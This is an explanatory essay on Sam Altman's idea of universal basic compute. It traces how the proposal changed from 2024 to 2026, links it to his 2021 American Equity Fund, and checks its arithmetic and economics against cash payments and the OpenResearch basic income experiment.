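# Sam Altman's universal basic compute proposal

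## What did Sam Altman suggest, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Universal basic compute is Sam Altman's suggestion that everyone receive a share of the computing power that runs advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They could use their share, sell it or give it away. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised the idea on the All-In podcast in May 2024 as a possible replacement for a guaranteed cash income. He has never written it up as a plan. He has described it only in interviews and in one sentence of an essay, and these versions differ on basic points, including what people would get.

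### The terms and the worry

Compute is the industry's word for the computing power used to train and run AI systems, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. AI companies measure the use of their systems in tokens and usually charge by the token. A token is a small unit of text or other data that a model reads or produces, equal to about three-quarters of a word in English. There is no fixed rate for converting compute into tokens, because a more efficient model gets more tokens out of the same chips. Altman made a similar point in the All-In podcast's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, saying that if OpenAI can make a model of the same quality twice as efficient, that is like having twice as much compute.

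Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI's stated mission is to build it and see that everyone benefits. Altman admits that the term is loosely defined. His February 2025 essay *Three Observations* describes AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields.

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions. The World Bank's version, which the newsletter writer Weeks cites in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, allows a few conditions. Altman supported universal basic income for years and helped pay for a large American experiment with monthly cash payments.

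The last term, the capital share, is the part of a country's income that goes to the owners of assets such as companies, machines and land, rather than to workers. AI could raise this share by replacing workers. For example, a firm might replace ten accountants, paid $1 million a year in total, with an AI service that costs $200,000 a year. The $200,000 goes to the AI company and, through it, largely to the owners of the chips and data centres. The other $800,000 goes to the firm's owners as higher profit or to its customers as lower prices. Hardly any of the $1 million is still paid as wages. If enough firms do the same, and the accountants can't find other work at similar pay, a growing part of national income goes to the owners of assets instead of workers.

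Altman had described the problem he wanted to solve long before he talked about sharing compute. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that AI would shift still more power from labour to capital, and that most people would end up worse off unless public policy adapted. His remedy then was a fund that would tax companies and land and pay the proceeds to adults.

### "A slice of GPT-7's compute"

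In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Altman said, "I think compute is going to be the currency of the future," and added that it might become the most precious commodity in the world (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). He was forecasting demand and did not propose here to hand compute out. But the later idea depends on something like this forecast being true, because nobody would pay for another person's share if compute were plentiful.

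Altman made the proposal two months later, in an answer of about two minutes to the All-In hosts, a group of technology investors. They had asked him about jobs and the cash experiment, and one asked why he had started the experiment. Altman said he began thinking about basic income in 2016, around the time he began thinking seriously about AI, because he expected AI to change the social contract as well as jobs. He disliked how government had handled most policies for the poor, and he believed that people would make good decisions if someone simply gave them money. He said cash would not solve every problem or make people happy, but it might solve some problems and put people in a better position to help themselves.

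Altman then wondered whether, now that he could see some of the ways AI was developing, there were better things to do than traditional basic income. Perhaps the future looked more like "universal basic compute", with everybody getting a slice of GPT-7's compute. GPT-7 was hypothetical, as OpenAI's leading model at the time was GPT-4. People could use their slice, resell it, or donate it to somebody for cancer research. Instead of receiving dollars, they would own "part of the productivity". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, which gives a cleaner text of the same remarks, agrees with the podcast transcript on all of this.

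Altman sounded tentative, saying "I wonder" three times in a few sentences. Nobody followed up, and one of the hosts moved straight on to what he called the gossip, Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI the previous November.

Altman did not say who would pay for the compute. OpenAI could give it away, governments could buy it with tax money, or a law could require AI companies to provide it for free, and each arrangement would put the cost on different people. He also did not say who would run the scheme, which would involve issuing the slices and tracking who had sold theirs. Nor did he say how long a slice would last. A right to the computing power behind one model is worth little once the company retires that model, unless the holder gets the same fraction of whatever replaces it. By "everybody", he could have meant every American or every person alive.

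His claim about ownership depends on those missing details. A monthly quota of computing time would be an in-kind transfer, a benefit given as a particular good instead of money. It would work much like a food voucher, except that the holder could legally resell it. The holder would own no chips and have no claim on OpenAI's profits. A permanent right to a set percentage of all compute would be much closer to property, since its holder would gain as the total grew. Altman's examples of using, reselling and donating compute are consistent with a monthly quota, but his talk of owning productivity fits only the permanent percentage.

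Altman's earlier remarks in the same conversation help explain why compute appealed to him. He wanted OpenAI to make its tools free or cheap so that people could "invent the future" themselves, rather than have an AGI in the sky invent it and shower it down on them. Cash is closer to the second picture, because people would simply receive what the machines produce, while compute would at least give them a tool. He also admitted that OpenAI could not yet afford to offer GPT-4-level technology to its free users, which suggests it was far from being able to give everyone a share of anything larger.

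### A "compute budget", or cheaper AI

Altman raised the idea again, this time in writing, near the end of *Three Observations* in February 2025. He argued that technological progress tends to improve health and prosperity on average but does not by itself make people more equal. He warned that "the balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up", and that fixing it might require early intervention. He was open to "strange-sounding ideas", such as a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI.

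The budget was for the whole world, which settled one of the questions from the podcast. The proposal no longer included resale or ownership. Altman now described the compute as something for people to use, and his target was that by 2035 anyone should be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025.

In the same sentence, Altman suggested an alternative, saying that driving the cost of AI as low as possible might have the desired effect in many ways. One of the essay's three observations is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. As evidence, he said the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is steeper than his own rule, which would give a 20- or 30-fold drop over that period. At tenfold a year, AI use that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in two years. If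 that continued for long, few people would need a compute budget to use AI of today's quality.

But cheap AI addresses a different problem from the one the paragraph began with. An accountant who has lost her job to an AI service gains little income from being able to rent the same service for a few dollars, because every firm that might have hired her can rent it too. She benefits from lower prices, and perhaps from starting a business, but she has still lost her wage. A budget that she could sell would bring in money, though the same number of tokens would sell for less each time their price fell. Altman did not address this tension in the essay.

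### A trillion tokens each

Altman gave the most specific version in July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast This Past Weekend (*#599*, 2025). When Von asked how anyone would still get paid, Altman's first answer was fairly optimistic. He said some jobs would disappear entirely, but he mostly expected new work to appear, because people's desire for better things, higher status and being useful to one another seemed to him limitless. He said people who struggled for food before the Industrial Revolution would look at today's jobs and conclude that their descendants were playing games. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that in the same interview he also expected the transition to be deeply unsettling for those who lose their livelihoods in the near term.

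*Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025) summarises two possible futures that Altman described, one in which powerful AI is free and makes everyone far more productive and wealthy, and another in which the value goes to AI's owners and society has to find a new way of distributing wealth. Universal basic compute is a proposal for the second future, and there would not be much for it to fix if new jobs appeared at good pay.

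In a world where AI does everything, Altman would prefer what he called universal basic wealth to universal basic income. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes his reasons. He did not think monthly cheques would be good for people. For himself, he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", so that he would feel he was taking part in something whose value would compound over time.

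He then gave an example with numbers, while calling the idea crazy. He supposed that the world's AI systems could produce 20 quintillion tokens (a quintillion is a billion billion). Companies and individuals would buy 12 quintillion on the market as usual. The other 8 quintillion would be divided equally among the world's 8 billion people, who could use their tokens, sell them, or pool them for a joint project. "Everybody gets one trillion tokens," Altman said.

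They would not. The division is

8,000,000,000,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 8,000,000,000 people = 1,000,000,000 tokens each,

which is one billion, a thousand times less than he said. A trillion tokens for each of 8 billion people would take 8 sextillion tokens (a sextillion is a thousand quintillion), or 400 times the entire supply in his example, market portion included. He was improvising in front of a comedian, and a slip over zeros is forgivable. It does change the picture of what people would hold. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, the length of some 7,500 long novels; a trillion would be 7.5 million novels. The money value of a billion tokens is another matter, and it depends heavily on which model produces them.

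The mistake doesn't affect the structure of the example. Altman set aside 8 parts in 20, or 40 per cent of world output, so each person's share is one twenty-billionth of the total. A rule could define that share as a fixed allowance, here a billion tokens, or as a fixed fraction of output. If the world's output grew tenfold, someone with the allowance would still receive a billion tokens, while someone with the fraction would receive ten billion. Altman spoke in numbers of tokens, which sounds like an allowance, but he wanted the scheme because the holding would compound, and only the fraction grows with the total. The fraction is therefore the more sensible reading, and Harvey also describes the idea as a portion of the world's AI capacity.

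This version is far more ambitious than Altman's 2024 remarks. Those covered only the compute behind one future OpenAI model, whereas under this version two-fifths of the output of every AI company in the world would have to go to the public. Altman still didn't say who would have the authority to require this of both American and Chinese companies.

### Compute, equities "or something else"

By 2026 Altman was stating the problem more bluntly. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he conceded that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital and that nobody knew what to do about it. He was speaking on 11 March at an infrastructure summit held in Washington by the investment company BlackRock, where he proposed increasing the supply of compute. In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he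 describes a business that sells AI "on a meter", like a utility, and advises it to "flood the market" because compute will go to the rich if it stays scarce.

This repeats the cheap-AI answer from *Three Observations*, but events since then have complicated it. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), Altman said that customers never used to bring up cost, but that it was now "all of a sudden a huge issue". Even when the price per token falls, bills may not fall if people use many more tokens, and AI companies short of compute cannot always meet demand. This scarcity strengthens the case for guaranteeing everyone a share of compute, but it also makes that share more expensive to provide.

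Altman moved away from the idea of cash payments most clearly in a podcast interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic. The listing for The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026) is dated 29 April, but Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*, which relays a 6 May Business Insider report, dates the conversation to 30 April.

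"I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did," Altman told Thompson, as quoted by Weeks. He said a fixed payment could be useful and was in some ways a good idea, but it would not provide what people would need once AI had shifted the balance between labour and capital. He argued that people would then need a shared stake in the gains, and he wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

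Giving everyone income-earning assets such as equities (company shares) is called universal basic capital, which has the same initials as universal basic compute. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reported that in June Altman privately told Senator Bernie Sanders he wanted the public to hold equity in AI companies. Compute was the whole idea in 2024, but by 2026 it was one of a few options.

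Altman's reasons for preferring ownership help explain the change, because few of them have much to do with compute. He objects that a fixed payment doesn't grow with the wealth around it, and that a monthly cheque gives people no sense of taking part. Company shares address both complaints at least as well as tokens do. A cash payment could also grow with that wealth if the law tied it to national income or to the profits of AI companies. Owners of compute, unlike owners of shares, can put it to work directly on a business or on somebody's cancer research. Altman mentioned that advantage in his first remarks on the subject, but he has never explained why it should outweigh the convenience of money.

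## How does the idea follow from his 2021 plan for an equity fund?

Altman wanted to make people owners three years before he talked about sharing compute. In March 2021, "Moore's Law for Everything" proposed a fund that would give people company shares as well as money. He offered the plan "in the spirit of a conversation starter", but it included tax rates and a dollar figure, so it is much easier to check than anything he has said about compute.

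### From cheap labour to shared ownership

Moore's law is the observation that, for decades, computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) predicted that AI would make prices fall in a similar way across the whole economy. It would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero, and goods would get cheaper too, because labour is a large part of the cost of most goods. He gave the example of a house that robots build with solar power, using materials found on land the buyer already owns. The house would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would fall once robots made the robots. He imagined housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years.

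Cheap goods don't much help someone whose labour sells for almost nothing. Altman expected people to find new jobs, but he thought many of those jobs would create little economic value in today's sense. He thought progressive income taxes had not worked very well so far and would then work much worse. He concluded that governments should tax capital instead of labour and distribute ownership directly, so that everyone would gain as companies grew.

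William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, discussed the essay with Altman at a seminar, transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale agreed about the income tax, which he said had been shifting from capital to labour. He was less sure about prices. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, and health care and education also depend heavily on human contact. Productivity barely rises in such work, but prices go up anyway because employers have to match the wages workers could earn elsewhere, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Gale thought Altman could claim victory if half the economy doubled its productivity every four years.

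This matters because Altman wrote that redistribution alone would not work if housing, health care and higher education kept getting more expensive. He could have replied that the cost disease depends on rising wages elsewhere and that AI would stop those wages from rising, but then haircuts would get cheaper because barbers had become poorer, which is the problem the fund was supposed to solve.

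### How the fund would work

Altman called his plan the American Equity Fund. Each year, every company above a size he did not specify would give the fund 2.5 per cent of its market value in shares, and private landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to all citizens over 18, who could spend the money however they liked.

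He preferred a tax in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore. A company could also issue new shares to pay the tax instead of using cash. The land tax comes from Henry George, a nineteenth-century American economist who argued that land gains value mostly from what other people build and do around it. According to Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*, Altman was quietly promoting George's ideas to heads of state in 2023, on a tour that was officially about AI regulation.

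The taxes would start low and reach 2.5 per cent only once GDP was 50 per cent higher than when the law passed. Altman noted that the last 50 per cent of growth, up to 2019, had taken 13 years, but he expected the next 50 per cent to come much faster because of AI.

### Where the $13,500 comes from

Altman estimated that within ten years each adult would receive about $13,500 a year. He started with $50 trillion of US companies and $30 trillion of private land, assumed that both would double in a decade, and took off 15 per cent because the tax would make them less attractive to own. The calculation is:

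- Companies: $100 trillion × 0.85 × 0.025 = $2.125 trillion
- Land: $60 trillion × 0.85 × 0.025 = $1.275 trillion
- Total: $3.4 trillion ÷ 250 million adults = $13,600 each

About $8,500 of this would arrive as shares and only $5,100 as cash.

Without the doubling, each adult would get half as much, or $6,800 at 2021 values with the same 15 per cent reduction. So far the stock market has grown roughly as Altman expected. US listed companies were worth somewhere near $70 trillion at the end of 2025, about where steady growth from $50 trillion to $100 trillion would have put them. At that value, the fund's shares would come to about $6,000 per adult. That value could fall quickly, though. In an article about Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund, The Nation (2026) warned that AI may be a bubble, and that a government that keeps its shares earns only the dividends, however high the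 share price. A citizen who keeps her shares would also earn only the dividends.

Altman wrote that the $13,500 did not depend on AI speeding up growth, but he seems to have overlooked the effect of the phase-in. At the old pace of 50 per cent in 13 years, GDP would be only about 37 per cent higher after a decade, and the full 2.5 per cent rates would not yet apply. His figure requires growth of at least 4.1 per cent a year.

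Altman's 15 per cent reduction is probably too small. In *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (2021), the economists Saez and Zucman proposed a similar tax for the G20 countries at a far lower rate, 0.2 per cent a year. They estimated that share prices would fall by about 5 per cent if investors want a return of 4 per cent a year, because 0.2 is one-twentieth of 4. This shortcut works only for small taxes. With a tax of 2.5 per cent, a share has to earn 6.5 per cent a year to cover both the tax and the investor's 4 per cent, so its price falls to 4/6.5 of its former level, a drop of 38 per cent. If land fell by as much, the payment would be about $9,800. A 15 per cent reduction would be right only if investors wanted a return of about 14 per cent a year.

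The land tax might also raise less than Altman expected. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of policies for an automated economy, cites an estimate that less than 5 per cent of all income goes to the owners of natural resources. In a US economy of roughly $20 trillion, that is less than $1 trillion a year, and a 2.5 per cent tax on $30 trillion of land would take $750 billion of it. If the estimate is even roughly right for American land, land prices would fall by much more than 15 per cent, which would reduce the revenue from the tax.

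### What existing shareholders would lose

A company that pays in new shares keeps all its cash and factories, so its existing shareholders bear the cost. Suppose a founder owns 10 million of a company's 100 million shares, and the company increases its share count by 2.5 per cent each year to pay the fund. In the first year it issues 2.5 million new shares, and the founder's stake falls from 10 per cent to 9.76 per cent. After ten years there are 128 million shares, and the founder owns 7.8 per cent. Each original shareholder's stake has shrunk by about 22 per cent. After 28 years the original shareholders would own half of the company, and people who had received shares through the fund, or bought them from those people, would own the other half.

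Saez and Zucman describe this kind of tax as a gradual "socialization" of corporate wealth, although at their rate it would take ten years to transfer 2 per cent of a company. Altman's fund would pass 5 per cent in its third year. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) cites industry estimates that AI companies might donate a stake of between 1 and 5 per cent to the US government.

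The founder could still get richer. If the company doubled in value over the decade, her smaller stake would be worth 56 per cent more than at the start. This is why Altman insisted that the tax must be much lower than companies' average growth rate. A company that didn't grow would gradually pass to new owners.

### Ways around the tax

One weakness Altman admitted was that companies might move abroad. He suggested "a simple test" based on how much of their revenue came from America. When Robert Long, an audience member at the seminar, asked how that would work, Altman answered that companies already report revenue by region. He hoped that all countries would eventually adopt the same rate, but called this "probably a pipe dream". Gale thought the international problems were solvable, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income. Saez and Zucman worked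 out a version in which a company pays in proportion to its sales in the taxing countries. At Altman's rate, a company that moved abroad but still made 60 per cent of its sales in America would owe 1.5 per cent of its value each year.

Companies might also avoid the tax by staying private. Altman would have let private companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue build up a tax debt for a limited number of years, then pay it in shares when they went public. Those that stayed private for a long time could pay in cash. Staying private has become a more important loophole since 2021. According to an argument published in Fortune (2026), the best growth companies now stay private for longer, and OpenAI was itself private when Altman wrote the essay. Saez and Zucman's remedy seems better to me than a delay, because large private companies would pay in shares every year and nobody would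 need to agree on their exact value.

Altman thought a larger problem was that companies would pay profits out to shareholders instead of reinvesting them. Money kept in a company adds to its market value, so it would be taxed every year, while money paid out would not. He offered no remedy. Saez and Zucman say companies would also borrow more instead of issuing shares, and they suggest taxing corporate bonds as well.

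Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner, but he worried that if the government taxed only companies and land, people would avoid the tax by moving their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that this mattered less than it seemed, because a yacht does not grow in value and compound. He had chosen companies because they have a share price, which makes them far easier to tax than a person's whole wealth.

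Land has no daily price, so Altman suggested having either federal or local assessors value it. If local assessors did it and too many properties in an area sold for far more or less than their official value, the government would reassess the rest of the area. If separating the value of land from that of buildings proved too hard, he would tax both together at a lower rate.

The politics may be harder than the valuation. A couple would receive $10,200 a year in cash from the fund, so they would pay more in tax than they received in cash if their land was worth over $408,000. They would also receive $17,000 in shares, but they might have to sell some to pay the tax. Voters already dislike property taxes. The Lincoln Institute's *Property Tax* page describes ballot initiatives in the autumn of 2026 to limit them, from Florida to Wyoming, following major reforms in more than a dozen states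 since 2023.

Altman's last worry was that voters would keep raising their own payments. He proposed a constitutional amendment to fix the range of the tax.

### From shares to compute

At the seminar, Ben Garfinkel asked why the government should hand out shares and not just money. Gale said the choice would make little difference at first, but that people are more likely to save shares than cash, so many more of them might build up some wealth over ten or twenty years. Altman said that someone who gets $3,000 in cash resents Jeff Bezos when Amazon's share price rises, while someone who gets an Amazon share is pleased. He later made much the same case for compute when he spoke of owning part of the productivity.

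Two other exchanges are closer to the compute idea. The economist Daniel Susskind objected that neither a basic income nor a share of assets gives people a way to contribute to society. Altman strongly agreed, and hoped that AI tools would let people make art, games and other things that their communities value. Unlike company shares, compute might help people do this. Jenny Xiao asked what would happen to countries without advanced AI, and Altman said the world would eventually need a global solution. His fund was only for Americans, while his later compute budget was for everyone on Earth.

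The rules on selling changed too. In 2021 Altman wanted to stop people from selling their future payments or borrowing against them, because otherwise the fund would not keep wealth fairly distributed over time. People could sell the shares they had already received, and they would get new ones the next year.

Others would ban sales altogether. Growiec and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate holdings of this kind, because otherwise the effect on inequality would collapse. The think tank People's Policy Project proposed a fund in which each adult owns one share that pays a yearly dividend and can never be sold. In 2024, Altman instead presented resale as one of the attractions of compute, but he did not say whether people could also sell their future slices.

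| | American Equity Fund (2021) | Universal basic compute (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What people get | Company shares and dollars, every year | A slice of GPT-7's compute |
| Who pays | Large companies' shareholders and private landowners | Altman did not say |
| Who receives it | US citizens over 18 | "Everybody" |
| Who administers it | A national fund, with federal or local land assessors | Altman did not say |
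| What people may sell | Shares they have received, but not future payments | Their slice; Altman did not mention future slices |

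## Would a share of compute serve people better than cash?

People can spend cash on whatever they need most, which gives it a large advantage over any other benefit. With $1,000, an accountant who has lost her job to an AI service can pay her rent, see a dentist or buy $1,000 worth of AI. If she instead gets AI tokens with a market price of $1,000 and can't sell them, she can only use them for AI. The tokens are worse for her than cash unless she would have bought them anyway.

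### When is a benefit in kind better?

Economists accept some exceptions to the case for cash. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) gives three: people may make poor decisions with cash, what one person owns may affect others, and the government may be able to provide something more cheaply than people can buy it. The paper is about whether governments should hand out capital, such as company shares. It does not discuss compute, so applying these exceptions to compute goes beyond its argument.

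One worry about a cash income is that many people would save too little of it or invest it badly, because they are used to living off their work. A monthly quota of compute wouldn't help, because computing time that isn't used is lost. A permanent percentage of all compute could work as savings if the holder couldn't sell it, but so could company shares with the same restriction. A better argument for compute is that people who have never used a powerful AI system may not know what it could do for them, and a free quota might persuade them to try one. A small quota would be enough for that, and AI companies already offer one to attract customers.

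Benefits to other people are a stronger reason to spread capital than to spread compute. Trammell and Ho suggest that if a few people owned most of the machines, they could gain undue political or economic influence, so wide ownership might protect everyone. But people who receive computing time own none of the machines, and any time they sell goes to the highest bidder. Donating compute to cancer research, as in Altman's example, would benefit others, but a government that wants more cancer research can fund it directly.

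Economies of scale are the weakest argument for giving people compute instead of cash. A public fund can buy stakes in private companies closed to small investors, but anyone with a bank card can already buy a few dollars' worth of tokens from the same data centres that serve large firms. The exception is people in places where AI companies don't sell their services.

### If people can sell their compute

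Altman addressed the problem of choice by proposing that people could sell their share. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* explained that owning a unit of a model such as GPT-7 could be more valuable than money. But if people can sell compute freely, it is worth what a buyer will pay for it, and the scheme becomes very similar to a tax-funded cash income.

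Suppose AI companies produce Q tokens a year, each token sells for a price p, and there are N people. Altman's example gave 40 per cent of the tokens to the public. The two schemes compare as follows:

- Tokens: each person receives 0.4 × Q ÷ N tokens and can sell them for 0.4 × p × Q ÷ N.
- Cash: companies sell all Q tokens, the government takes 40 per cent of the revenue, and each person receives 0.4 × p × Q ÷ N.

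The companies keep 0.6 × p × Q in both cases. People who want to use AI also end up in the same position. If each share is a billion tokens and the price is $1 per million, someone who wants to use 300 million tokens keeps them under the first scheme and sells the rest for $700. Under the second, she receives $1,000, spends $300 on 300 million tokens, and has $700 left.

This result assumes that all tokens are alike and sell at one price, that selling them is free and unrestricted, and that companies produce the same amount under both schemes. In practice, selling would cost money, because billions of people would each have a small quantity to sell and most would probably use a broker. If brokers kept 5 per cent, someone who sold a $1,000 share would lose $50, and 8 billion such sellers would lose $400 billion in total.

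People would lose more if resale were limited. Someone who could use only 50 million of her billion tokens would get nothing for the other 950 million. The chips reserved for those tokens would also sit idle unless the company could use them for other customers.

The assumption of one price is the least realistic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reported that in May the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens (those the model writes). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30. A company that sold 50 million tokens at each price would earn $1,700, and a 40 per cent levy would take $680. If the law instead required the company to give away 40 per cent of its tokens, it could choose 40 million of the cheaper ones, worth $160, or about 9 per cent of its revenue. A law would therefore have to specify the model, or define the share in terms of chips.

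Companies also charge different customers different prices for the same model. This would be harder if people could resell their share, because businesses charged the full price could buy from the public instead. Companies give some tokens away for free. Google was serving about 1.2 billion tokens a second, roughly a quarter of the estimated world total, and probably used many of them for the free summaries on its search pages. A levy on token sales would raise nothing from those tokens, but a share of all tokens would include them.

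The last assumption, that companies would produce as much, matters under both schemes. A company that keeps 60 per cent of its revenue will build a data centre only if it expects at least $167 of revenue for every $100 of cost, where cost includes a normal return for investors. If companies passed all of this on to customers, a token price of $1 per million would rise to $1.67. Customers would buy less, and companies would build fewer data centres. Giving away 40 per cent of the tokens would have the same effect. The government could avoid most of this by taxing only the profit left after companies had deducted the full cost of new data centres, but it would then raise less money.

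Growiec and colleagues add that owners would have an incentive to move their capital abroad unless countries cooperated. They discuss one plan that would be harder to evade, in which governments limit the total amount of compute and sell permits to build it, so companies would have to pay before they built anything. Governments would pay the proceeds to citizens, giving everyone a share of the income from compute in cash without having to sell a token.

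### What a billion tokens is worth

Altman's example gives each person a billion tokens once its division error is corrected. If that is a year's supply, it is worth $1,000 at $1 per million tokens and $10,000 at $10. At the lower price, supplying 8 billion people would cost $8 trillion a year, or about 7 per cent of world GDP. That is about 200 times what Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put at close to $40 billion a year.

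Customers currently pay for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, but reading is much cheaper. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. It assumes that the model reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, and that most of the reading is discounted because the system has already stored the text. On those assumptions, $300 buys about 130 million tokens in total from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 650 million from Kimi K2.6. An engineer spending $300 a day on Opus would use a billion tokens in eight days.

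| Price per million tokens | Value of a billion tokens | Yearly cost for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| $0.46 (Kimi K2.6, reading and writing) | $460 | $3.7 trillion |
| $1 | $1,000 | $8 trillion |
| $2.31 (Claude Opus 4.7, reading and writing) | $2,310 | $18.5 trillion |
| $10 | $10,000 | $80 trillion |
| $30 (GPT-5.5, writing only) | $30,000 | $240 trillion |

So $1 is a reasonable price for a mixture of tokens, at least by May 2026 standards. The totals in the last two rows are unrealistic, because $80 trillion is around two-thirds of world GDP and $240 trillion is about twice it. Nobody could sell that many tokens without the price collapsing.

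The world also produces far fewer tokens than Altman's 20 quintillion a year. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion a quarter, or 160 quadrillion a year, so Altman's figure is 125 times as large. If companies gave away 40 per cent of the tokens they process today, each person would get 8 million a year, worth $8 at $1 per million.

Token use has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach 20 quintillion in a little over two years, if there were enough chips. But Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run a model of a given size was growing only 3.4-fold a year. If token use grew at that rate instead, it would reach 20 quintillion in about four years.

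### A percentage or a number of tokens?

By then, a billion tokens might sell for far less than $1,000. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest when a score was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

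At that pace, a fixed allowance of tokens would quickly lose its cash value. If the price of tokens from a model of a given quality fell 13-fold a year, an allowance initially worth $1,000 would be worth $77 after one year and about $6 after two. The accountant could still do as much with her tokens as before, but selling them would no longer cover much of her rent. An allowance that always came from the newest model would hold its value better, because companies can charge more for the best model available.

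A fixed fraction grows with the total. In November 2026, Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. If companies sold all of that capacity, someone with a fixed fraction would receive 4.6 times as many tokens as the year before. Her share would keep its money value as long as prices fell by no more than

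1 − 1 ÷ 4.6 = 0.78, or 78 per cent.

A 4.7-fold fall in price is just over that limit, and would leave a $1,000 share worth about $980. A 13-fold fall, or 92 per cent, would leave it worth about $350. The $350 is probably too low, because Roodman and Bye's measure includes improvements in the models. A better model gets more useful work out of the same chips, so the holder would have more to sell than growth in capacity alone would provide. But capacity may grow more slowly in future. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same period, and at that rate the limit would be a price fall of 62 per cent.

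If the tokens are sold at market prices, a fixed fraction of them is worth a fixed percentage of everything customers spend on AI. Its value rises when total spending rises, even if each token gets much cheaper. Someone who expects AI to take over most of the economy should therefore want a percentage, while someone who only wants to be sure of having an AI assistant may be content with an allowance.

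Cash payments can grow in the same way if the law ties them to national output or the total capital stock, but Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby for slower increases. That is a reason to give people a share of an asset instead of a payment that politicians can adjust, though company shares would work as well as compute.

### What the cash experiment found

Altman's doubts about cash come after one of the largest tests of it in the United States. OpenResearch, a nonprofit he helped fund, gave monthly payments to 3,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois for three years. According to OpenResearch's *What would happen if we asked bigger questions?*, one-third received $1,000 a month and the rest, the comparison group, received $50. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* notes that public bodies, including the US National Science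 Foundation, helped pay for the research, which led to three working papers, on employment, health and household finances.

The effect on work was small. The economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues found that people who received $1,000 worked an average of one to two hours less a week than the comparison group. Single parents reacted more strongly. The 19th (2024) reported that by the end of the study, single parents who received $1,000 were about 4 percentage points more likely to have left their jobs than those who received $50, possibly to look after their children. Luke Shaefer, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan who has studied cash payments, called the employment effects modest and said they ruled out the idea that people given money simply stop working.

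Wired's *Here's What Happens When You Give People Free Money* reported that people spent much of the $36,000 on food, housing and transport. The money did not significantly improve their physical health or long-term finances. Stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell during the first year, but Futurism quotes the researchers as saying that these gains faded in the second and third years. In its summary, OpenResearch said that cash alone could not deal with chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

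These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped $1,000 a month would change people's lives, but they don't favour compute over cash. People would have to sell their tokens before they could pay for food, rent or transport. The payments were also worth much more than Altman's share of compute would be at current prices. A billion tokens a year would match the $12,000 a year in cash only at a price of $12 per million tokens.

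The experiment can show how poor Americans use extra money while most of their neighbours get none and jobs are still available. It can't show how rents, prices and wages might change if everyone received a payment, or what effects the taxes to fund it would have. The recipients also knew that the money would stop after three years, so they had good reason not to give up a job. After AGI, there might be so little paid work that it would hardly matter whether a payment discourages it. According to the University of Chicago Urban Labs' *ORUS Initial Findings* (2024), the first papers don't cover long-term outcomes or benefits to children. Nobody in the study received compute, so it offers no direct comparison between compute and cash.

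### Agency, growth and the price of AI

According to Harvey's summary, Altman replies to the case for cash by saying that people want agency and a stake in the future. His own experiment weakens the point about agency. OpenResearch reported that the cash gave people "greater agency to make decisions that worked best for their lives", including moving to a different neighbourhood, and that recipients also showed more interest in starting a business. Compute would give more agency to someone whose plans depend on AI, but she could use cash to buy compute.

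A cash payment that rose with AI revenue would also give people a stake in growth, though some may value ownership for its own sake, as Altman says he does.

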